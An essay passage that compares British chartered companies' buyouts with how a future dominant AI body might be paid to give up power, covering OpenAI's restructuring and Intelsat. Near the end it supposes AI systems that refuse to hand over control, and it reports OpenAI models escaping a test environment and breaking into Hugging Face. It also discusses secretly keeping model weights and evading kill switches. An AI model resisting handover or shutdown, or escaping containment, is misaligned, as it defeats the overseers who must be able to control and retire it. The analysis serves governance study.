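The economist Daron Acemoglu answered the theory in a 2003 article, "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" He argued that such bargains fail because no outside authority can enforce a promise against whoever holds political power. A ruler that takes money to govern better can keep the money and govern as before. If it hands over power instead, its successor can refuse to pay, and the former ruler no longer has the power to force payment.

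*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this problem to explain why some governments resisted railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and the Russian empire had 501. A group with enough power to block a technology could instead let it in and tax the proceeds, so it has a strong reason to block it only if the change would also threaten its power to tax. A common explanation for such gaps, that established businesses block new technology to protect their profits, doesn't account for this option to tax.

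In their model, a monopolist controls the government and can pay to keep out a more efficient rival. Suppose the monopolist collects 100 in taxes from citizens and earns 10 from its own business, which it would lose if it admitted the rival, but it could then collect 20 by taxing the rival. If it is certain to stay in power, it gains 10 by admitting the rival. If admitting the rival cuts its chance of staying in power to one half, it can expect 60 by admitting the rival and 110 by keeping it out, so it will spend up to 50 to keep the rival out.

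Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that British and German landowners put up with industry because they expected to remain powerful, while those in Russia and Austria-Hungary expected to lose control. They admit that this explanation is speculative. Russia changed its policy after defeat in the Crimean War showed the danger of falling behind. Their later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), concludes that elites block development only when they face limited political competition and a threat to their power, and that foreign threats may make them less inclined to block it.

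The laboratory test also supports the argument about promises. Groups did better when players had more ways to commit to their promises, even if doing so required redistributing political power. A player in an experiment risks far less than a ruler does, so this is only modest evidence about real handovers.

### Why the companies could trust the buyer

Chartered companies had an unusual advantage because they had always relied on British courts and statutes, rather than their own police or soldiers, to make London pay. They could still use those courts and statutes after they stopped governing. Two years after the Royal Niger Company lost its charter, the law officers told ministers to share mining licence fees with it. Canada could not simply repeal the order of 1870 that protected the Hudson's Bay Company's land.

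Britain also acted as an intermediary in the sale of Rupert's Land, with a deadline for the transfer to Canada. Canada withheld its payment until it could take over peacefully. These arrangements meant that neither the company nor Canada had to rely entirely on the other's word.

Other companies obtained security or prompt payment. The East India Company had a reserve fund, and the British South Africa Company received cash on the day its rule in Southern Rhodesia ended.

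Parliament could have repealed any of these protections, so the law alone does not explain why the companies trusted Britain. In *Transition Policy*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (2003) considers a government that seizes all private capital once and promises never to do it again. The seizure would raise a fortune, and it would not discourage future saving if people believed the promise. But investors would not believe it, and the government would probably lose more from their distrust than it had gained. British ministers had similar reasons for caution, since they borrowed most of the money for the Niger payment and many potential lenders to a government could also buy a company's shares.

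Shareholders also kept their political influence in Britain after losing power on the Niger or in Rhodesia. Joseph Chamberlain, for example, owned Niger shares while his department prepared to take over the territory. In this respect the shareholders were closer to the landowners of Britain than to those of Russia.

Lobengula had no comparable protection against the company that held his concession. The Métis had a promise backed by a British Act, but many could not afford to wait for the land. The companies' protection was also limited, as the British South Africa Company found when Britain was about to leave Northern Rhodesia.

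### Conditions that favoured a sale

These were the conditions that made the companies, and Leopold, more willing to sell or made a bargain easier to reach:

- A stronger government could remove the ruler, or could at least make staying expensive.
- Governing lost money, or no longer protected the ruler's profits.
- The ruler had land, minerals or a business that it could keep without governing.
- The ruler could still enforce the bargain after giving up its powers, usually through British courts.
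- The owners lived elsewhere and mainly wanted money.
- A successor was ready to govern, and somebody could pay.
- The retained rights looked cheap to the government that was giving them up.

Few of the sales met every condition. The Royal Niger Company made good profits and wanted to stay, and Leopold was a king with his own army.

Two of these conditions also work against each other. A government that can easily strip a ruler of its powers can often take away its compensation too, so the threat lowers the price but makes any promise of payment less believable. Britain could make both the threat and the promise believable because it was much stronger than the companies but usually respected their property. The companies might have demanded full payment in advance if Britain had had a worse reputation, and far more money if it had lacked the power to force them out.

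### Did the Niger payment cause the Rhodesian claim?

When a government pays one ruler to leave, others may expect the same. In the Niger debate of July 1899, according to Hansard, John Dillon said that if Britain refunded one company's losses on government, it could not deny the British South Africa Company a refund, and that this would eventually cost £10 million. Sydney Buxton added that paying a company more the more it lost each year would set a dangerous precedent. Sir Michael Hicks Beach replied that Parliament would judge each company on its own record, and gave the example of the East Africa Company, which had received far less.

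The British South Africa Company later claimed nearly £8 million, so Dillon was nearly right about the size of the demand. But in 1898, a year before the Niger payment, the company had asked ministers to treat its deficits as a future public debt. It presented its claim two weeks after the 1918 judgment, and *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* describes the claim as part of the strategy the company adopted after that ruling. The judges' reasons for allowing repayment would have applied equally if Britain had paid the Niger company nothing.

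The Royal Niger Company recovered roughly all of its deficit with some interest, while the Cave award covered little more than half of the Rhodesian claim and included no interest. This suggests that the commissioners gave little weight to the Niger terms.

The earlier payment may still have affected what the company expected. In July 1917, a year before the judgment, the board admitted to shareholders that it might lose the land but assured them that they would then get "a large and satisfactory settlement". The directors may have been thinking of the Niger payment, or they may just have trusted their lawyers.

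The settlers' demand for a tax on the company's land is enough to explain why the company removed land sales from its public accounts in 1902, so the removal need not be the behaviour that Buxton feared. The Niger payment probably did not cause the 1918 claim, although it may have encouraged the company to think that a refund was normal.

### The cost of expecting compensation

Even if one payment does not cause the next, people who generally expect compensation may change how much they are willing to pay for a privilege. The economist Gordon Tullock (1975) called one version of this problem the transitional gains trap. His main example, according to AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (2023), was the taxi medallion, a licence that cities issue in limited numbers.

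If a taxi medallion adds £1,000 a year to a driver's income and the interest rate is 5 per cent, it should sell for about £20,000. The first owner makes a large gain. As Holcombe explains in *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (2019), a driver who buys the medallion later earns only an ordinary return on the £20,000, because the price already includes the value of the privilege. If the city then abolishes the limit on medallions, the second driver loses £20,000, while the first owner keeps the gain.

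Investors who bought Hudson's Bay Company stock after the refloating of 1863 had suffered a real loss, but if Canada had fully compensated them, it would in effect have been paying for the promoters' profit.

Investors who expect a government to buy out a chartered company generously will also pay more for its shares, which makes it easier for promoters to start another such company.

Tullock, quoted by AdamSmithWorks, advised that "we should try to avoid getting into this kind of trap in the future." Adam Smith had given similar advice about trade monopolies two centuries earlier. If a government had already created a monopoly, he wanted it to remove the protection slowly and after a long warning, so that owners of buildings and equipment had time to adjust. Long notice can therefore replace some of the compensation, but the public has to live with the monopoly for longer.

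Kaplow also argues that interest groups, which already have too much reason to lobby for privileges, will lobby harder if they expect compensation when the privilege ends. The legal scholars Ramseyer and Nakazato had argued in 1989 that guaranteed compensation reduces lobbying because owners no longer need to fight repeal. Kaplow replies that they ignored the lobbying to get the privilege. He does not claim to know which effect is larger, and calls his remarks on government behaviour largely suggestive.

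Whether to compensate an owner depends largely on whether the public wants people to make the investment. Kaplow points out that if a government is known to seize dangerous assets, people will buy fewer of them, which is desirable, but if it seizes useful capital, they will produce less. Hicks Beach compared the Royal Niger Company's spending to a tenant's improvements to a farm, which a landlord would want to encourage. Dillon thought Britain should not have wanted the company's empire. If he was right, the fear of losing their investment without compensation would have usefully made companies less eager to conquer territory.

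Kaplow also argues that governments should analyse gains and losses in the same way. The Niger and Rhodesian settlements refunded much of what the companies had lost on governing, but gave Britain no share of what the companies might later earn from the rights they kept. A company that expects such terms can take larger risks, since the public will cover some of its losses and it will keep the profits.

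### What happens if a government refuses to pay?

Refusing all compensation would remove the incentive to acquire power in the hope of selling it. The objection is that rulers who already have power would then fight harder to keep it.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much harder a ruler would resist without an offer. Suppose the ruler can reduce the chance of losing its rights from 30 to 10 per cent by spending money on lawyers, lobbying or soldiers. Refusing to leave would then be worth 92 instead of 76, so without an offer the ruler would spend up to 16 on resistance. If the government offers a price of 20 and lets the ruler keep rights worth 60, the ruler can have 80 without a fight and would spend at most 12 on resistance. At a price of 32, it would gain nothing by resisting.

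Taxi owners and broadcasters who have paid a great deal for their licences may strongly resist deregulation, and Kaplow accepts that compensation may reduce or end their opposition. But politicians can buy off the opponents of a bad reform as well as a good one, and they are likely to compensate the losers with the most influence. In Rupert's Land, for example, the money went to the company, not to the Cree and Saulteaux.

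Michael Trebilcock, the law and economics professor who wrote *Dealing with Losers*, is more hopeful about reform. He notes that many countries have privatised state companies and deregulated industries since the 1980s, despite the idea that concentrated interests can block such changes. He thinks political leaders can achieve major reforms if they soften the losses and appeal to citizens' values. His examples show that governments can overcome powerful opponents, but compensation is only part of the method he recommends.

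The history of the chartered companies doesn't settle whether payment makes a ruler cooperate in leaving. When Parliament offered the East India Company nothing new, the Company resisted only with petitions, but its shareholders already had their dividend. Leopold agreed to a price for the Congo and still had its archives burned.

Requiring governments always to pay could also keep rulers in power longer. Kaplow cites Cordes and Weisbrod's finding that American federal highway money tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements. It is easier to move a road than to leave a bad government in place, but ministers who face a large bill may still decide to wait. Britain wanted Rupert's Land to have a working government but would not pay for one itself.

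Governments can reduce these problems by choosing carefully what to pay for. Deficits are a poor basis for payment because the ruler partly controls their size. A fixed sum for an orderly handover by a certain date gives the ruler less reason to overspend beforehand. Some of the money may also need to go to the people who carry out the ruler's orders, as the 1859 protest by the East India Company's European soldiers showed.

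## Would a dominant AI body have reason to sell?

No dominant AI body exists, but several recent proposals describe who would run one, what it would control and who could stop it. They are detailed enough to allow a comparison with the chartered companies.

Whether a dominant AI body would have reason to sell depends on what kind of body it is. It could be a treaty organisation that restricts everyone's AI development, a joint laboratory that develops AI for several governments, or a company that gains the power of a state while developing AI for its shareholders.

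### What the proposals would create

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants no one to build superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for this purpose. The treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

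To enforce these limits, member countries would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. A group would count as large if it had more computing capacity than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft's commentary suggests the United States could do this by using its power to take private property for public use, which requires it to compensate the owners. If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could sabotage or bomb facilities being used to develop superintelligence.

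A council would run the organisation, with the United States and China as its first members, each holding a veto. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says these two might remain the only members.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress from the research organisation Forethought, describes a joint laboratory that would build superintelligence under shared control. Its author expects many of the details to be wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States and eight allies would found the project and hire one or more companies to do the development. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's ban. Countries that refused to stop training models above the project's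 limit would be shut out of AI-related trade.

A company could become dominant without any treaty, either by getting far enough ahead of its rivals or with a government's help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses how an American president could use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce computing power to a government project, which might in effect stop everyone else from training the most capable models. Experts disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. If the government hired a company to run the project, the company would owe its monopoly to the state, much as a chartered company owed its powers to the Crown.

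| | Treaty organisation | Joint laboratory | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Chip controls, inspections and members' armed forces | A monopoly on training the most capable models | A lead over its rivals |
| Who decides | The United States and China | Member governments, with 52 per cent of votes for the United States | Directors and shareholders |
| Income | Contributions from council members | Investment and sales of AI services | Investment and sales of AI services |
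| Who could stop it | Either council member, by leaving | Founding members, through kill switches in the data centres | Its home government |

### Would anyone still have power over it?

The chartered companies were subject to Parliament and the British courts. Among possible dominant AI bodies, a company would be in the most similar position. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a private company less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. But a takeover would give the company's AI to a government that already has an army. When Britain replaced the Royal Niger Company, the people of northern Nigeria came under a stronger ruler.

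The treaty organisation would be an agency controlled by its two council members, the United States and China. They could change its rules together, and either could leave after a year's notice. Other members could only recommend changes. A country that left would have to remove or disable its large groups of chips, and members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. The organisation would therefore be closer to a ruler for everyone else, and anyone who wanted to buy it out would have to deal with Washington and Beijing.

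Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and one to ten people might then control it.

A joint laboratory could be much harder to remove. Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions its AI systems followed. If those systems then did AI research, they might quickly produce superintelligence, which the project could use to disarm every other military power and prevent anyone else from catching up. The project might later choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

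In the previous section's bargaining model, a ruler in no danger of losing its rights would accept 40 to leave. If staying in power became ten times as valuable, the ruler would require 940.

This argument depends on AI improving very quickly, for long enough, and without much help from outside suppliers. Forethought calls its examples speculative and also considers a future in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. A laboratory with a lead of a few months would still have reason to bargain. But governments might not know how large the lead would be until it was too late to make a credible threat, so it would be risky to build the laboratory on the assumption that they could buy it out later.

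### What would it be giving up?

The Hudson's Bay Company could stop running courts and still sell furs, but an AI laboratory's income and power would both come from the same models. A model that can design a drug may also be able to plan a cyberattack, so a laboratory that kept its best models to sell access to them would give up little of that power.

A laboratory that handed its models to a new operator could instead keep a share of the profits, as the Royal Niger Company kept half the mineral royalties. Forethought's plan separates ownership from control, at least on paper, by letting companies buy shares in the laboratory that earn profits but carry no votes.

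The buyer would also need to know that the laboratory had handed everything over. Unlike the Hudson's Bay Company when it gave up Rupert's Land, a laboratory could secretly keep a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, so that no single country could use them alone. A hidden copy of a large model is of limited use without chips, which are easier to find than copied files. But searching the world for hidden chips would require inspections much like those in MIRI's treaty, so governments might need another powerful AI body to check that the first was gone.

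The treaty organisation would have no commercial business to keep if it gave up its powers. It would cost its council members money every year, and a similar expense made the British South Africa Company eager to give up government once it had lost its land. But the United States and China would be paying for protection from each other's AI, and an offer of money would not make them feel safer. Better evidence that superintelligence could be built safely might reassure them. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

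Payment could even be harmful, because a developer that expected to make a fortune from superintelligence would have good reason to pay for an early end to the restrictions, whether or not the danger had passed.

### Could anyone pay enough?

Suppose a joint laboratory expected to earn $10 trillion a year indefinitely. At 5 per cent interest, that income would be worth $200 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. The figures are invented, but a laboratory that could automate most work might reasonably expect profits on this scale, and no government could match them from its existing revenue.

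Governments could pay a laboratory's owners by promising them part of the future income from its AI, as Parliament in India and Belgium in the Congo paid out of what they were buying. The governments would not need much cash, but the owners would have to believe that they would keep paying after taking control.

Money might also matter less to people whose AI could supply almost anything they wanted, but they would still care about things AI could not produce, such as land, official recognition and safety from prosecution. Governments could grant some of these while giving up little. They would be most valuable to a leader who expected to live under someone else's laws one day, but a leader who felt completely secure might not expect that.

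Under Forethought's plan, the laboratory would pay other countries to accept its power, rather than being paid by them to give it up. It would set aside 10 per cent of its shares for countries that agreed not to train the most powerful models, sell them access to its AI, and promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. This is meant to give them less reason to steal the models or race to build their own.

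### Who would enforce the bargain?

The chartered companies could still turn to British courts after they gave up power. The owners of a dominant AI laboratory would be handing the most powerful technology in the world to a new operator that owed them money. An international court could rule in the owners' favour, but the operator might be able to ignore the ruling.

The owners could protect themselves by keeping the power to shut down the data centres until they had been paid in full. This would give the buyers a strong reason to pay. But the owners would not have entirely given up their rule, and they could use the same power to demand more money.

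A sale between several strong states would be easier to enforce. If the United States sold its share of the laboratory to the other members, it would still have its army, its markets and the half of the data centres that Forethought would put on its territory, so it could probably make the buyers pay. But the other members might doubt that it had given up control, for the same reasons.

### Who would get the money?

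Any payment for ending the treaty organisation would have to go to the United States and China. Paying its Director-General would be bribery and would achieve little, because the council could dismiss whoever held the post. The Director-General could tighten or loosen some limits in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them.

The United States would own 52 per cent of the joint laboratory, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and other countries and investors the rest. A sale would presumably require an amendment to the treaty, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. The other shareholders could not reach two-thirds without the United States, and any four founders could block a sale that it wanted.

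If the members divided the money according to their shares, the United States would get just over half. That might not be enough to persuade it to sell, because it would be giving up its income and also its control, since the voting rules let it make most decisions alone. A smaller member with little influence might accept the same price per share.

An AI company's shareholders could accept an offer, as those of the Hudson's Bay Company did in 1869. But Forethought warns that the chief executive of a company with AGI might outwit or ignore the board. The shareholders could then vote to sell a company they no longer controlled.

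Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that advanced AI could replace them all with systems loyal to one person. A buyer would then have no staff to compensate, unlike Britain, which angered the East India Company's European soldiers when it took over from the Company. But a leader who didn't want to sell could use AI to stay in power indefinitely without anyone's help.

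If AI systems made the body's decisions, money might not persuade them to sell. Company directors could spend a payment on themselves after company rule ended. An AI system would accept one only if that served the goals its training had given it, and some goals would be easier to achieve by staying in control. It also would not grow old, as Leopold did. Even if the body's human leaders agreed to sell, they might not be able to make their systems comply. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The incident shows why a buyer would want proof that the people signing an agreement controlled the AI. An AI system that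 people had reliably trained to hand over power when asked would be easier to retire than most human rulers, but a buyer would need a way to check that the training had worked.

### Reasons it might agree

A dominant AI body might be less secure than assumed in the irreversibility argument. Its members would have different interests, and each might fear that another would take it over. Forethought's plan gives every founding government access to kill switches in the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project. Unless somebody disabled the switches, the smaller members could also use them to press for a sale or a change of control.

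The body would need chips and electricity as well. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government that controlled one of these suppliers could bargain with the body even if no court had authority over the body. An embargo on new chips would work slowly, since the old ones would keep running. Cutting off electricity would work at once, but only the government of the country hosting a data centre could easily do it.

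These weaknesses may not last. Forethought observes that an international project could include the entire chip supply chain, leaving few outsiders able to threaten it. Adding more countries would make it harder for any one of them to seize the laboratory, but also harder for the rest of the world to put pressure on the project. In time, AI-controlled robots might build the factories and power stations the body needed.

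The officials of a dominant AI body would probably have families, homes and savings in countries with courts, and many might welcome a pension and immunity from prosecution. Company directors in London were also willing to stop governing when they could do so comfortably. This gives some reason to hope that the body would sell, as long as people run it and expect to live among everyone else afterwards.

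### What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up and kept

In 2025 the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI gave up part of that control in exchange for a larger share of the company. Public officials supervised the deal, which is a recent example of people putting a price on rights over advanced AI, although OpenAI is not a dominant AI body.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Four years later it created a for-profit business to raise money and capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case meant "all of humanity". The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated changes to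 the plan, and OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the nonprofit's rights before and after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Running the business | Direct control over management | Sole power to appoint directors, and a shared power to remove them |
| Safety | Covered by its general control | A committee that can halt the release of a model |
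| AGI | The right to govern it | No separate right |
| Profits | About 2 per cent of the shares, and all profits above the cap | 26 per cent of the shares, and a right to more if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor (2025), valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. If the company issued no new stock, it would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion for the nonprofit to receive its extra shares. Like the royalty on Nigerian minerals, this arrangement avoided an argument about how much an uncertain asset would be worth.

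Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, also exchanged some rights for others. It received 27 per cent of the new company (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025). It gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services (Fortune, 2025).

It is hard to tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object on condition that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain replies that outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI has not published the details of the old profit caps or said how many extra shares the nonprofit might receive. If AGI turned out to be extremely profitable, the profits above the cap could have been worth far more than a quarter of the company.

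The nonprofit's loss of its right to govern AGI could matter soon. *Not For Private Gain* cites a 2026 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of that year.

Critics also doubt that the nonprofit can use the control it kept. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Since then, the chair of its safety committee has testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model and that nobody resisted, which is some evidence against Weissman's view. But in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and all but one of the nonprofit's directors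 also sat on the company's board.

OpenAI's nonprofit could still give up the rest of its control. Its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, and the agreement with the California Attorney General lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give them up. The board would have to give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change that ended the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes under the agreement. The nonprofit therefore has much of what made the chartered companies' bargains possible, including valuable property, a business that can continue without it, and a government that can enforce the terms.

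The nonprofit's payment may also affect how it uses its remaining power. By September 2026 its shares were worth nearly $200 billion. Not For Private Gain warns that the promise of extra shares could make the nonprofit favour speed, because it will receive them only if the company grows fast enough. Yet the nonprofit's safety committee is supposed to decide when the company should slow down.

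## Could the terms of departure be fixed before a body becomes powerful?

Founders can usually get stricter terms from a body before it has money and allies than afterwards, but those terms must still be in force when somebody needs them. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, when it was a fairly small laboratory, and removed the cap in 2025, when it was worth about $500 billion.

British ministers wrote terms for ending company rule into both African charters in the 1880s. Governments did something similar in 1964 when they founded Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites.

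### The review of 1914

Clause 33 of the British South Africa Company's charter gave the Crown its first chance to revise the company's governing powers after twenty-five years. Ten days before Queen Victoria granted the charter, The Spectator had wrongly reported that it was "only to last for twenty-five years".

If the two sides could not agree on compensation for public buildings and works, the clause let the Treasury, a department of the buyer's own government, set the amount. Clause 31 gave the company some protection by requiring courts to read any uncertain wording in the "most favourable and beneficial sense" for the company, as The London Gazette shows.

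The date gave critics a deadline. In August 1913 an MP asked for an inquiry that could report to Parliament before 29 October 1914, when the twenty-five years would end (Hansard (1913)). The date also worried investors. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* recounts that Jameson, the chairman, told shareholders in February 1913 that the company was unlikely to lose its charter, because most settlers disliked the alternatives. The shares still fell sharply over the following months.

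That December the Colonial Secretary, Lewis Harcourt, asked the law officers what would happen if he let the date pass. Their reply, held in the Public Record Office, was that the Crown had to change the charter then or wait another ten years. The Crown could not shorten the interval, and it had no other power to change the terms unless the company misused the charter. The review clause therefore also protected the company by guaranteeing its position between reviews.

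Ministers were not ready when the date came. In February 1914 Harcourt told MPs only that the review covered administrative and public matters (Hansard (1914)). In early July another MP asked whether mineral royalties would count as public revenue or company profit if the Crown repealed the administrative clauses in October. Harcourt described a working arrangement that the government had accepted provisionally (Hansard (1914)). Three weeks later he declined to discuss who owned the land, because the Privy Council had not yet decided (Hansard (1914)). Britain went to war in August. Most of the settlers' representatives supported company rule, and nobody else was ready to govern, so ministers extended it for ten years.

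The company made concessions in return. Ministers could still change the charter that October, so the company had a reason to accept terms it could have refused after that date. According to a Colonial Office letter of November 1914 in the Public Record Office, the company agreed that the Crown could act between review dates if the Legislative Council asked for responsible government. It also accepted a limit on compensation for new public works.

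The *Draft Supplemental Charter* sets out that limit. The company could claim nothing for works built after October 1914 entirely from administrative revenue, such as taxes. If that revenue had covered part of the cost, the company could claim only for the rest. For example, if it built a courthouse for £10,000, including £6,000 of administrative revenue, and the building was worth £8,000 at the handover, it could claim 40 per cent of that value, or £3,200. Without this rule, the company might have claimed the full £8,000, and the public would have paid for much of the building twice.

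The early exit proved more useful than the review dates, since the company's rule did not end on a review date in either territory. Southern Rhodesia received responsible government a year before the next review, and Northern Rhodesia passed to the Crown by agreement.

### A date does not settle who pays

The Royal Niger Company's charter had no review date. In Hansard, Hicks Beach blames the company's heavy spending on its belief that its rule was permanent. If he was right, a fixed term might have saved Britain some of the £300,000 it repaid.

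The British South Africa Company's record makes this doubtful. Its directors knew from the beginning about the 1914 review but still ran up deficits for which the company later claimed nearly £8 million. They expected to own the land whoever governed it, and the charter did not say who would bear the company's losses. To prevent the dispute over that claim, ministers would have needed to set a rule about deficits as well as a review date.

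Ministers could revoke the Niger charter without waiting for a review date, but it contained no terms on compensation, so Parliament had to argue about the price. The charter did bar the company from transferring the rights it had gained from its treaties without the Secretary of State's consent, according to The London Gazette. Otherwise, directors who expected revocation might have sold those rights to a foreign buyer first. An AI body that expected to lose its powers could likewise sell copies of its models, and it would still have the originals.

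### How Intelsat changed hands

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Members invested money, paid to use the satellites, and received a return. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system and hired other companies to build the technology.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) suggests that governments could organise an AI project along the lines of Intelsat. Intelsat's first agreement gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions required another 12.5 per cent on top of the American share, so the United States needed at least some European support.

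European governments accepted this partly because it was temporary. The agreement required the United States to convene negotiations on permanent terms, which had to protect members' investments and let every member help set policy. Hadshar finds that American negotiators expected to make promises about the later terms in exchange for early control, and tried to make the temporary terms last as long as possible.

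The negotiations opened in February 1969, and the new agreements, which took effect four years later, capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Intelsat took over management from COMSAT after a transition that lasted until 1979. The United States gave up its majority under an agreement it had signed before Intelsat's first satellite flew.

The United States had expected its technological lead to shrink, however, so it was giving up votes that it might have struggled to keep anyway. Hadshar notes that it might be less willing to make that trade if American dominance in AI were growing.

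Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then it was competing with fibre-optic cables and other satellite operators, and the United States no longer needed it to win influence in the Cold War. Intelsat had moved several satellites into a separate company, New Skies, in 1998. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law that threatened Intelsat's access to the American market if it did not privatise.

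In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites, contracts and debts to a new company registered in Bermuda. Intelsat's members, by then from more than 140 countries, exchanged their investment stakes for a proportional number of shares. Congress required the company to sell shares to the public to reduce the old members' ownership, but postponed the deadline several times and then relaxed the requirement. Private investors bought the company in 2005 for about $3 billion, and the former members could finally turn their shares into cash.

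A small intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, remained to supervise the company's public duties, which were to maintain worldwide coverage, offer access without discrimination, and protect service for poor or isolated countries that depended on it. Governments also kept the legal rights to the orbital positions and radio frequencies that Intelsat had used, and licensed them to the company. This gave governments a stronger hold over the company than a written promise would have.

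An AI consortium would resemble Intelsat more than a colony. Its members would be investors and customers with governments of their own, and they could exchange votes for shares without deciding who would run the courts and police. But Intelsat had lost its monopoly before it privatised, and its satellites never gave it the power to stop members from leaving. A private company that received a dominant laboratory's models might be as hard to control as the consortium had been.

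Forethought proposes an AI laboratory founded under a temporary agreement modelled on Intelsat's. Members would have to replace the founding treaty within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could decide when the project had reached AGI.

Five years could be too long if the laboratory gained a decisive lead soon after reaching AGI. The draft also has no provision for a missed deadline. Intelsat's temporary terms stayed in force while governments negotiated. In the AI project, the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, would gain the most from delay. The founders could remove that incentive by agreeing that the American share would fall automatically to 40 per cent if there was no new treaty by the deadline.

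### Terms that founders could add

Forethought sets no price for buying out the laboratory and no procedure for paying it to hand over power. The founders could add such terms, some of which have precedents in the charters or Intelsat.

They could make the laboratory's powers expire unless members voted to renew them. Its rule would then end if members did nothing, whereas in Rhodesia inaction prolonged the company's rule. Under Forethought's rule for major decisions, the four founding members who could block a sale could also block a renewal, so with an expiry date they could use the veto that protects the laboratory to end its powers.

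A powerful laboratory could get around this by making itself hard to replace. If hospitals, banks and armies depended on its models, members might renew its powers for fear of losing those models. The laboratory might also exaggerate the danger from rivals shortly before the vote. But the danger could be real, and letting a monopoly lapse with no replacement might start a race to build more powerful systems. Members would need to prepare a successor well before the date, which British ministers had not done by 1914.

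Separate custody of the chips and model weights would make it harder for the laboratory to ignore an expiry date. Under Forethought's plan for dividing the encrypted weights, six founders would have to agree to unlock them. After the expiry date, founders could refuse any further unlocking, much as governments could withhold Intelsat's frequencies.

But a laboratory has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so whoever controls the data centre may be able to copy them. Forethought recommends this encryption only if it proves technically feasible. The laboratory could also use its models to help train a new one outside the custody arrangement. A ban on transfers, like the one in the Niger charter, would make this illegal, but to enforce it inspectors would still have to find the chips used for the training.

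A purchase price fixed at the start would prevent the laboratory from demanding more as it grew stronger. Parliament set the price for redeeming the East India Company's dividend in 1833 and paid it in 1874. For a laboratory, the founders could promise to return investors' money with 8 per cent interest a year. If investors put in $500 billion, the price after ten years would be:

$500 billion × 1.08¹⁰ ≈ $1.08 trillion

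Investors who knew this price would have less reason to bid the shares far above it. That would reduce the problem of compensating people who had bought a privilege at its full market value. But if the laboratory were worth $20 trillion by then, its owners would lose nearly $19 trillion by selling, so they would have a strong reason to resist or to get the price changed. A price based on investment also rewards spending, so the laboratory could raise it by overpaying suppliers that its owners controlled. Outside auditors would have to approve costs before they counted toward the price.

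The founders could also limit what the owners kept after a sale. The Royal Niger Company's share of mineral royalties had no upper limit, though Sir George Goldie himself valued the mineral rights at £1 million. If Britain had capped the payments at that amount, Nigeria would have saved about £1.88 million by 1946 and another £1 million in 1950, when it bought out the claim.

An AI company could evade a cap on its share of profits by moving them to a related business that the cap did not cover. It could also ask to renegotiate once the cap began to matter, as OpenAI did. A cap on income would not stop former owners from keeping privileged access to the models, which might be worth more to them than the money. The founders would have to limit that access separately.

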